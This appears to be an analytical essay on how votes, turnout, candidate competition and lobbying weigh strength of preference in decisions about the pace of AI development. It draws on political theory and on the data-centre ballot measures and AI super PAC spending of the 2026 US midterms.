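*A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) defines intensity as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. By that definition, a cashier who is behind on rent may care little about AI because housing matters more to them, even though losing their job to a machine would be a disaster. A retired enthusiast with few other political interests may care intensely about the pace of AI development even though it hardly affects them. Valuing preferences in dollars puts everyone's answers in the same unit, but a dollar matters more to the cashier than to a rich person.

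People may also not know how strongly they feel, or may have a reason to exaggerate. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, doubt that polls with "strongly" and "mildly" options measure intensity in a way a political system could use. They also distinguish what people want from what they think they ought to do, as with a man who longs to take his pay and disappear but goes home to his family out of duty. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might be desperate to see what the next model can do and still vote for a slower pace. A calculation based on desires would count that engineer as favoring faster development.

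One could fix the premise by measuring stakes directly, in lost earnings or years of life. But then officials or economists would decide how much each citizen's interests count, and the citizens' own answers would matter less.

### Intense wants and strong beliefs

In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), the political theorist Peter Jones distinguishes between people who disagree because they want different things and people who disagree because they hold different beliefs about whether a policy would work or would be right. He questions whether intensity is relevant to beliefs at all, and better measurement would not solve that problem. If two people disagree about whether a bridge will hold, the one who feels more strongly is no more likely to be right.

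Much of the disagreement over AI's pace is of this kind. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to cause it. The case for speed depends on beliefs too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some people expect the first country with human-level AI to dominate the world, which gives them a reason to want their own country to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think racing would be a mistake, because a rival might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI.

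Adding up valuations mixes these beliefs with what people want. In an earlier calculation, 22 of 100 people believed that a faster pace would raise their chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point, and avoiding that was worth $220,000 to them in total. This total is too low if they are right, because the risk then threatens all 100 people and avoiding it is worth $1 million at $10 million per life. It is too high if there is no added risk, because avoiding it is then worth nothing.

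Summing willingness to pay in effect averages people's beliefs. If 22 people expect an added risk of 0.1% and the other 78 expect none, the mean is 0.022%. At $10 million per life, that comes to $2,200 a head, or $220,000 for all 100 people. A majority vote would instead follow the median belief, which is zero.

A better calculation would use one probability for everybody, based on the best evidence, and let only people's preferences differ. A public statement from late 2025, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a similar division. Its signatories want a ban on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, which is a matter of belief, and "strong public buy-in", which is a matter of preference.

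### Galton's ox

If experts cannot agree on a probability, somebody has to combine their estimates. Galton (1907) argued for the median, because a majority of voters would reject any other estimate as too high or too low. The median also depends less than the mean on any single estimate, so Galton recommended it to juries setting damages and councils deciding on grants.

In Galton's best-known data, the mean happened to be more accurate than the median. People at a livestock show guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter, and Galton found that the median of 787 guesses was within 1% of the true weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, went back to the original papers and corrected some errors. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, which matched the ox's weight.

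The result for one ox doesn't settle whether the mean or the median is the better estimate. In *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Karl Pearson acknowledges that the median is usually less accurate than the mean, but agrees that it can be more reliable in cases like a jury's. In general, the mean does well when errors are moderate and fall about equally on both sides, and the median does well when a few estimates are wildly wrong.

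Suppose five experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 12%, nearly all of which comes from the two highest estimates. Someone who thinks the expert who said 50% is a crank should prefer the median. But someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right figure should act on 12%, because that is the probability of a catastrophe under that assumption. The choice between the median and the mean depends on how credible the extreme estimates are, and the passion of the people who hold them is not evidence that they are credible.

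There are also reasons to trust any crowd less on AI risk than on the weight of an ox. The people who guessed the ox's weight wanted to win a prize, and a reader of *Nature*, where Galton published the results, suggested that most of them were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. Nobody has practice estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a respondent who wants a slower pace can inflate the estimate without penalty.

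In *Balancing democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) trace the defence of majority voting as a way of finding the truth to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large group will almost certainly choose correctly. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Voters get much of their information about AI from the same news reports, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and it's hard to know whether their accuracy is closer to 55% or 45%.

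### Equal votes for unequal stakes

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, some people would still have more at stake than others. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this the intensity problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). The hard case is when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority passionately prefers another. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Dahl wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it "intolerable" in this case. Hill reports that Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about the western lands.

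Dahl did not think any constitutional rule could solve the problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book. Equal representation in the Senate, for instance, gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they feel strongly. Dahl thought minorities depend instead on a broad consensus about basic values, which excludes the most harmful options before anyone votes. The nearest thing to such a consensus on AI is US voters' support for mandatory standards, though that support does not settle how strict the standards should be.

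Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in the hard case and appeals only to stability. They imagine two couples choosing how to spend an evening. Three of the four hardly mind what they do, while the fourth is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, though some theorists find it obvious that the fourth person should get his way. They are concerned with cooperation, because a government that ignores strong feelings loses some of the willing help it needs to achieve its aims.

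With AI, this reasoning would favour the people who can cause the most trouble, such as developers who can move abroad and residents who can obstruct data centres. It would not favour a dying patient, however much a faster pace would be worth to them, because they have no cooperation to withhold.

Other writers defend majority rule despite the hard case. The political scientist Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey also quote, conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm 50% plus one to overrule passionate dissenters. But he called the case artificial and thought it would not arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. The main egalitarian argument for majority rule is that equal votes express equal standing. Citizens don't have to prove that a decision matters to them to get a vote, and their vote doesn't count for less because a neighbour stands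 to make a fortune. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) reports that Dahl, in a later book, argued that only political equality justifies majority rule. On this view, letting the 8 supporters overrule the 64 opponents would treat the opponents as lesser citizens, even if the total gain were real.

Equal standing may not require equal votes on every question, though. People don't find it insulting to have no vote on another town's streetlights. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. But somebody would have to judge those stakes, and rich or well-organised groups are best placed to argue that theirs are large. In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, Shapiro similarly argues that people with intense preferences and plenty of money can easily hijack institutions for public deliberation.

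Defenders of majority rule can also say that losses even out, because people in the mild majority on one issue will be in the intense minority on another. This is a good reply for issues like streetlights, but it fails when the loss is permanent, as it would be for a patient who dies waiting for a treatment or for everyone killed in a catastrophe.

People with equal votes can also consider each other's interests. An opponent in the 100-person example would lose $1,000 from the faster pace, while the other 99 people would gain a net $33,000. If this opponent cared about other people's dollars just over 3% as much as their own, they would vote for the faster pace. But if the supporters are so rich that the faster pace lowers total wellbeing despite its net gain in money, an altruistic opponent has even more reason to vote no. Voters can therefore take strength of preference into account without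 changing the voting rules, as long as they know roughly what others stand to gain or lose. Kendall and Carey would call this optimistic, since they think voters struggle to express even their own preferences through an election.

### Risking the lives of people who refuse

Under the first premise, that policy should do the most good overall, benefits to some people can justify a risk of death for others. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström objects that AI companies are risking eight billion lives and have asked almost nobody.

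Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, supports this objection. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains that, on this theory, morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. Contractualists typically compare objections one person at a time and do not add up small benefits to many people. Each supporter could therefore cite only their own gain of $12,000, not the combined $96,000, and $12,000 is a poor justification to offer someone who would face a 10% risk of death.

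Patients can object to a slower pace. Suppose that faster AI would give one patient a 10% chance of being saved and expose each of 99 other people to a 1% risk of death. On average, this would save a tenth of a life and cause about one death, so a utilitarian who counted only lives would reject it. A contractualist who measures each objection by the change in that person's own risk would accept it, because the patient's 10% is larger than anyone else's 1%. Some contractualists avoid this result by considering the people who would actually die, whose objections are as strong as the patient's.

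Utilitarians reply that nobody can avoid imposing risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that every driver exposes other people to injury, and that we consider this reasonable. A slower pace also imposes a risk, since patients who die waiting didn't consent to the delay. Häggström accepts part of this reply, agreeing that if everyone had a veto, as patients do over their own treatment, almost no project that affects many people could go ahead.

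Driving is an imperfect comparison, however. Most people who face the risks of traffic also benefit from roads, and no car crash can kill everyone. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he hesitates to rely on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Small risks also accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk that continued AI development causes extinction. If developers instead took a 2% risk with every new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release.

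Häggström calls for collective consent rather than individual vetoes, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This would favour majority vote over total willingness to pay, because people can agree to a risk by voting but not by having an economist add up what avoiding it is worth to them. A faster pace currently seems to lack such consent, since 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast. But American voters can't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

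### Other people's lives and people who cannot vote

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what people get for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that utilitarians should not count external preferences. Otherwise, how much a person's interests count depends partly on how much other people like that person. A patient with a disease that attracts public sympathy would count for more than one whose disease carries a stigma.

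Following this rule could change the total substantially. At least 30% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly but don't expect it to harm them personally. If 30 of the 64 opponents in the 100-person example object only for other people's sake, removing their valuations would raise the net value of the faster pace from $32,000 to $62,000. The rule would also remove some supporters' valuations, such as those of people who want faster AI only so that strangers can have new medicines.

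Leaving out all concern for others seems too strict when those others can't speak for themselves. Children have no vote and rarely appear in surveys of willingness to pay, so their parents' concern may be the only sign of their interests. Children also have more years to lose in a catastrophe and more time to wait for benefits. By Bostrom's formula, if AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, a child with 70 years left breaks even at a 22% risk of death, far lower than for an old person. Counting children would probably move the mean towards caution, although a child with a fatal illness could gain more from faster development than almost anyone.

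Future generations could matter far more because there may be so many of them. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10 quadrillion future people on Earth. If each of their lives counts as much as a present one, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Many philosophers doubt that preventing someone's existence harms that person. Häggström now considers the appeal to future people unnecessary, since AI may threaten people already alive.

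Counting future people does not necessarily favour caution either. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because AI might save humanity from other threats. If faster development prevented more extinction risk than it created, the same 10 quadrillion lives would be a reason to go faster. Counted fully, those lives outweigh all the valuations a survey could collect, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether faster AI makes extinction more or less likely.

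## How turnout and elections carry strength of preference

Everyone has one vote, but not everyone uses it, and candidates don't try equally hard to win every voter. Either fact could make strong preferences count more than weak ones under ordinary majority rule. If the effect were large enough, elections would already follow the mean valuation, and the conflict in the 100-person example would disappear.

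### Why a small group can outvote a large one

Krishna and Morgan, in a 2012 draft of their paper, consider an electorate in which 90% prefer one candidate and the other 10% care more than nine times as much about the outcome. If voting is compulsory, the 90% win. If voting is voluntary and takes some time or trouble, the 10% win. The argument has four steps:

1. A vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. People therefore vote only if their stake, multiplied by their chance of being decisive, is greater than their cost of voting.
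2. Suppose costs are spread evenly upwards from zero and everyone has the same chance of being decisive. Someone with 12 times the stake is then 12 times as likely to vote, so each side's expected votes are proportional to its total stakes.
3. In fact a vote for the side that is behind is slightly more likely to be decisive, which raises that side's turnout. This narrows the gap but can't reverse it. If the side with the larger total stakes were behind, its members would have the better chance of being decisive as well, and would cast more votes than the other side, which is a contradiction.
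4. In a large electorate the chance of being decisive is tiny, so only people who can vote at almost no cost take part. Close to zero, most distributions of cost look even, so step 2 holds more generally. The number of voters still grows with the population, and the side with the larger total stakes wins almost certainly.

If each group in the 100-person example were a million times larger, the 8 million supporters of a faster pace would have $96 billion at stake and the 64 million opponents would have $64 billion, a ratio of 1.5. After the adjustment in step 3, the faster pace would get about 1.3 votes for every vote against it.

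This calculation measures the cost of voting in dollars, but voting mainly takes time. If losing an hour reduces everyone's wellbeing by the same amount, turnout depends on how much wellbeing people have at stake, and the utilitarian pace wins rather than the efficient one. In the version where the supporters are richer and a dollar is worth a quarter as much to them, their stakes are equivalent to only $24 billion, and the slower pace wins.

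This result does not hold when a larger majority is required. Krishna and Morgan find that under a two-thirds rule, opponents' stakes in a change count four times as much as supporters' stakes, rather than twice as much, because opponents are also more likely to cast a decisive vote. The eight supporters in the original example would then each need to gain more than $32,000.

### Where the argument breaks down

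The theory predicts unrealistically low turnout. If voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20, the model implies that only about 700 supporters and 535 opponents would vote, out of 72 million people with a stake. A supporter would stay home if voting cost as little as a fifth of a cent.

Millions of people do vote, so most of them must have some other reason. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a sense of civic duty to the calculation. In data from three US presidential elections, they found that people were more likely to vote if they cared about the result or felt a duty to vote, and duty made the larger difference. Duty brings out people with weak preferences as well as strong ones. If more than one in eight of the 64 opponents vote out of duty, they outnumber the supporters even if all eight supporters turn out.

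*Altruism and Voting* offers another explanation, that people vote for the good of society. Each voter's chance of being decisive is still tiny, but the benefit is multiplied by the number of people affected, so many people have reason to vote. Voters rely on their own beliefs about what is good for society, so people who expect AI to kill everyone, or to cure most diseases, would turn out at the highest rates whether or not they were right.

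Krishna and Morgan's draft also assumes that the cost of voting is unrelated to a person's side or stake, but very ill patients may gain most from faster AI and find it hardest to reach a polling station. If voting costs supporters of faster AI more than 1.5 times as much as it costs opponents, the slower pace wins. Where voting is compulsory, as in Australia, turnout can carry hardly any information about how strongly people feel.

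Krishna and Morgan are more cautious in the published version (2015) than in the draft. They let the size of the electorate vary widely and identify conditions on people's stakes, their costs and the number of voters that guarantee the utilitarian result. They also show that elections can produce the opposite result without those conditions. Even the draft's result requires that some people can vote at almost no cost. If voting cost everyone at least $1, the number of voters would stay small however large the population, and step 4 would fail.

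Voting also takes time. *Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) examines elections in which everyone has the same stake and the level of support for each side is known beforehand. As the population grows, every voting rule eventually does worse than skipping the election and choosing the side with more supporters. Polls already show which side of the debate over AI's pace has more supporters, so an election would be worth voters' time only if it revealed how strongly people feel.

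Some referendums require a minimum turnout. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, find that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, a better rule is to give votes for and against a change different weights and keep the default if the weighted sum is too low.

### Candidates who compete for persuadable voters

Even if everybody votes, candidates may respond to strength of preference. The median voter theorem assumes that candidates know exactly how each person will react to a policy. In the 1980s Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan, and later Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull, modeled elections in which candidates can only estimate the probability that a person will vote for them.

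Suppose every $1,000 a person gains or loses from a candidate's policy changes the candidate's chance of winning that person's vote by one percentage point. In the 100-person example, a candidate who promises a faster pace can expect to lose a total of 0.64 votes among the 64 opponents and gain 0.96 among the 8 supporters. Both candidates therefore promise the faster pace, although most voters dislike it.

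With many possible paces, let mᵢ be person i's valuation of a small further increase and sᵢ the change in their probability of voting for a candidate per dollar. Under suitable conditions, competing candidates settle where

s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + s_N m_N = 0.

If s is the same for everyone, this is the efficient pace. If s varies, candidates give more weight to people whose votes are easier to move. Lindbeck and Weibull applied this idea to parties that offer money to different groups and found that groups with many wavering voters do well. In the 100-person example, the advantage of promising a faster pace disappears if the opponents' votes are 1.5 times as responsive as the supporters'.

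In Coughlin and Nitzan's version, voters respond to proportional changes in their wellbeing. Candidates then maximise the sum of the logarithms of people's wellbeing, which favours those who are badly off.

Elections also limit how much one person's stake can count. If someone starts with a 50% chance of supporting a candidate, that chance can change by at most 50 percentage points, whether they stand to gain $50,000 or $5 million. An election can therefore reflect moderate differences in intensity, but it can't fully reflect the very large stakes that may dominate the mean valuation of AI's pace.

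### Trading votes on different issues

Legislators can express the strength of their preferences by giving up votes on issues that matter little to them. For example, three legislators might face two bills. The first speeds up the approval of medical AI. It is worth $5 million to a district with a large hospital and costs the other two districts $1 million each. The second pays to retrain truck drivers. It is worth $5 million to a second district and costs the other two $1 million each. Both bills fail by two votes to one, even though each has a net value of $3 million.

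If the first two members trade votes, both bills pass. Each of their districts gains $4 million, the third loses $2 million, and the total gain is $6 million.

But the traders have no reason to consider the third district. If each bill were worth only $1.5 million to its sponsor's district, the first two members would still gain $500,000 each from the trade. The third district would still lose $2 million, and the three together would be $1 million worse off.

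Ordinary citizens can't easily make such deals, because with a secret ballot they can't check how the other person voted. The eight supporters in the 100-person example would also need 29 of the 64 opponents to change sides, but they have only eight votes on other issues to offer in return.

### When pace is one promise among many

At an election, a preference about pace counts only if it could change someone's vote. Suppose that the difference between two candidates on all other issues is worth $5,000 to every voter in the 100-person example, and that each group is split evenly between the candidates. If one candidate promises a faster pace, none of the 64 opponents switches, because $1,000 is less than $5,000. But the candidate wins the votes of the four supporters who preferred the rival, because each of them stands to gain $12,000.

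They would also switch for $6,000, although the supporters' total gain of $48,000 would then be less than the opponents' loss of $64,000. Bundling can therefore give a minority more influence than its total stakes justify. That minority could as easily be frightened voters as enthusiasts, as long as they care enough to vote on the issue alone. In practice, some of the 64 opponents would be torn between the candidates, and even a $1,000 loss could decide their vote.

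The American midterm elections of November 2026 show how hard it is to isolate one issue's effect when each candidate takes positions on many. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as a "top issue" for a majority, but a voter can name several major factors. AI came last in the ranking of 13 issues mentioned earlier.

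These voters also had other reasons to choose Democrats. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that they cared most about economics and preferred Democrats on that and nearly every other issue. The promises about data centres also involved other concerns. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, and a voter could support that change just to save public money.

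In the Texas governor's race, the two candidates moved in the same direction on data centres. Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium, and Stanciuc reports that Governor Greg Abbott, six weeks before losing to her, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. This is roughly what the theories of electoral competition predict. But the closer two candidates are on an issue, the less we can infer from the result about what voters want on it.

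### Local votes on data centres

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue separately from the bundle of issues. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that US voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres by 13 November 2026 and favoured limits in 46. Forty-one of the measures were on the 3 November ballot. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 measures against data centres that passed and 13 in favour that failed. Nine of these 40 were non-binding.

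The questions varied a great deal. The table draws on Bonatesta, McCauley and Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for special tax districts worth or costing at least $10 million | Passed, 2,710 to 1,371 |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for a project over $450 million on a former car plant site | Passed |
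| Grove City, Ohio | Require voter approval for projects above set limits on land, power or water use | Passed |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone residential land for industry (four measures) | Failed |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centres in one area | Failed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra review of some developments, including data centres | Failed |
| Hollis, Maine | Pause new or larger data centres for 180 days | Vote on 8 December |
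| Mandan, North Dakota | Ban data centres that use 25 megawatts or more | Vote on 15 December |

None of these questions was about the pace of AI, and the one in Port Washington didn't mention data centres. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood.

Strength of feeling helps determine which towns vote on data centres at all. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Collecting signatures for an initiative takes much more effort than voting. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning plan needed 15,611 signatures and handed in 24,053. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. Mahoney also reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development across the November measures, but these voters did not come from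 a random sample of American towns.

Neither Bonatesta nor McCauley gives turnout or campaign spending, so we can't tell from their tallies whether the people who cared most were more likely to vote. Turnout probably did little to filter out weak preferences on 3 November anyway, because people were already at the polls to choose members of Congress and answering one more question took almost no effort.

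### From a town's vote to a national choice

These votes are better evidence than an opinion poll in one respect, because poll respondents give up nothing, while residents who passed a binding ban gave up some chance of the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that data centres can bring (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But we can't tell from the margin how much more the residents would have given up.

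A local vote is also a poor test of what people want nationally, because the costs and benefits fall on different people. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 10,000 residents $500 in noise and higher bills, and benefit 300 million other Americans by $1 each. Every resident could reasonably vote against it, although the national gain would be $300 million and the local loss only $5 million. Because the company could build somewhere else, even residents who want faster AI might vote against the data centre, and those who want slower AI would achieve little by voting for a ban in one town.

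But if enough places refuse, companies may run out of other places to build. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Local decisions could then slow AI development across the country without any vote on whether the slowdown was worthwhile.

The December votes in Hollis and Mandan could provide some evidence of how strongly residents feel, because they don't coincide with a national election and taking part requires more effort. If opponents of data centres made up a much larger share of voters than of residents in a poll, that would suggest they cared more than supporters.

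## Lobbying when gains are concentrated and risks are spread out

Between elections, people can pressure officials by hiring lobbyists, funding campaigns or organising protests. This gives strong preferences more influence, because someone with a lot at stake can give more money and time. But people have to organise first, which is much easier for a small group than a large one.

### Why the few organise and the many don't

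The economist Mancur Olson explained the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign changes the pace of AI development, everyone who wanted the change benefits, whether or not they contributed, so each person is tempted to let others contribute instead.

Suppose a $10,000 campaign would decide the matter in the 100-person example. Any of the eight supporters, who each gain $12,000 from a faster pace, could pay for it alone and still come out $2,000 ahead. No opponent would pay $10,000 to avoid losing $1,000. At least 11 of the 64 opponents would have to share the cost for each to come out ahead, and each would rather be one of the 53 who pay nothing.

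The same reasoning limits how much people give. A donor pays all of each dollar but gets only a share of the benefit. In a group of eight equal members, someone thinking only of their own gain stops giving when another dollar would bring the group less than $8, or less than $64 in a group of 64.

In a real country, the 8% who want faster AI are about 20 million adults, and most of them would find organising as hard as their opponents do. The small group in Olson's sense is the founders, investors and companies with the most money at stake. An investor with $10 billion in AI companies recovers a $25 million donation if the donation raises the value of those holdings by 0.25%. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a slightly faster pace recovers a $25 donation only if the donation cuts the chance of that pace by 25 percentage points, which no $25 donation could do.

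Olson knew that some very large groups do organise. They usually offer members something that outsiders can't get, such as insurance or help in a dispute with an employer, and lobby as a by-product. A trade union, for example, can oppose an AI bill without asking each member to pay for a campaign about AI.

### Four kinds of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on many people or on a few. The table adds an AI example for each of his four types.

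| | Many people bear the costs | A few people bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people benefit** | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund research on AI safety | Entrepreneurial politics: a few developers must pay for safety audits |
| **A few people benefit** | Client politics: a faster pace enriches developers and adds a small risk for everyone else | Interest-group politics: a data centre earns money for its owner and burdens its neighbours |

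Olson's argument implies that the few will usually win in client politics and block the policy in entrepreneurial politics. Wilson observed that entrepreneurial policies sometimes pass, typically when a politician, campaigner or journalist mobilises a public that would not have organised by itself. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

The type also depends on what people believe, because someone who expects faster AI to kill their children has a far larger stake than someone who expects it to make customer service slightly worse.

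### Becker's case for competing lobbies

The economist Gary Becker was less pessimistic. In a 1983 paper, he modelled politics as a contest in which groups spend money and effort to influence policy. The losers from an inefficient policy lose more than the winners gain, so they have more reason to lobby.

Suppose each of the eight supporters gains only $3,000 from the faster pace instead of $12,000. The gains now total $24,000 and the losses are still $64,000, so the faster pace is inefficient. If both sides were equally good at turning their stakes into political pressure, the opponents would stop it.

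But groups differ in how well they deal with members who don't contribute, and Becker argued that a group's success depends on how well it does this compared with its rivals. If the supporters get more than 2.7 times as much pressure out of each dollar at stake, the faster pace wins anyway.

Lobbying can sometimes improve the outcome. If the eight supporters in the original example lobbied successfully for the faster pace, they would correct the majority's mistake, at least by the standard of total willingness to pay.

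### The price of a policy

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman made the trade-off exact in "Protection for Sale", a 1994 paper on how industries obtain tariffs. Their government maximises

C + aW,

where C is the political contributions it receives, W is the total welfare of the population in dollars, and a is how much a dollar of welfare matters to it compared with a dollar of contributions. An organised group offers more for a policy the more its members gain, dollar for dollar. The government therefore acts as if it gave each organised person's gains and losses a weight of 1 + a, and everybody else's a weight of a.

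With gains of $3,000 each, and only the eight supporters organised, the government chooses the faster pace if

(1 + a) × $24,000 > a × $64,000,

which is true when a is below 0.6.

The faster pace lowers total welfare by $40,000, so the government will not agree to it for less than a × $40,000. If a is 0.3, the supporters must pay $12,000, or $1,500 each, which leaves them with half their gain. If a is 0.6, they must pay $24,000, which is their whole gain.

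Not all the opponents have to organise to prevent this. When a is 0.3, contributions from 13 of the 64 are enough.

An organised cautious side can also cause a mistake. Suppose only the 64 opponents are organised in the original example, where the faster pace is worth $32,000 in total. The government then rejects the faster pace whenever a is below 2.

Some evidence suggests that a is much higher than that. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to US trade barriers in 1999, they found that the government gave welfare dozens of times as much weight as contributions. With an a that large, the eight supporters could not buy an inefficient pace. However, a group can also influence a government without contributing, by threatening to fund an official's opponent or by changing what officials believe. If lobbyists convinced the government that the losses were $20,000 instead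 of $64,000, it would choose the faster pace without any contributions.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's visible political spending in the United States goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes two rival networks:

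- **Leading the Future** started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws.
- **Public First** started some months later to counter it and supports stricter rules. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections.

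The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Olson expected this kind of small, rich group to organise first.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went into the contest over one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law, and defeating him could frighten other legislators away from similar bills. Sledge notes that the AI networks were copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions in 2024 to punish critics and reward allies.

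Bores lost even though the cautious side, which supported him, spent about twice as much as his opponents. Stan puts the spending at just over $8.1 million against him and about $15 million in favour. An article posted by Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, gives $8 million against and more than $18 million in favour, roughly $12 million of it from Public First. The two counts evidently include different groups. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate, which Encode's general counsel took as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

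Fox News reports that Leading the Future took credit for primary wins elsewhere, in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Such claims are hard to assess because a donor can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

### The retreat from contested races

Before the general election, the two networks spent much less. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts their spending at $8.5 million by late October. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it still had $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

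Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Annie Andrews, the Democratic Senate candidate in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". When voters dislike a donor, the donor's money can lose a candidate more votes than it wins. Grossman and Helpman's model leaves this problem out because it treats every contribution as a benefit to the politician.

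Spending on safe seats can still make sense. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the networks may want "a few friends in Congress", because members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. A candidate in a safe seat will almost certainly be in office to help its donors. The retreat from contested races therefore doesn't mean the industry stopped trying to influence Congress.

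The table shows the results of some races in which AI groups spent money. It uses figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
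| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost |
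| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Public First called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Stan cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. It was a good year for Democrats, so we can learn little from these results about what AI money can do. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres also helped Democrats in some important races.

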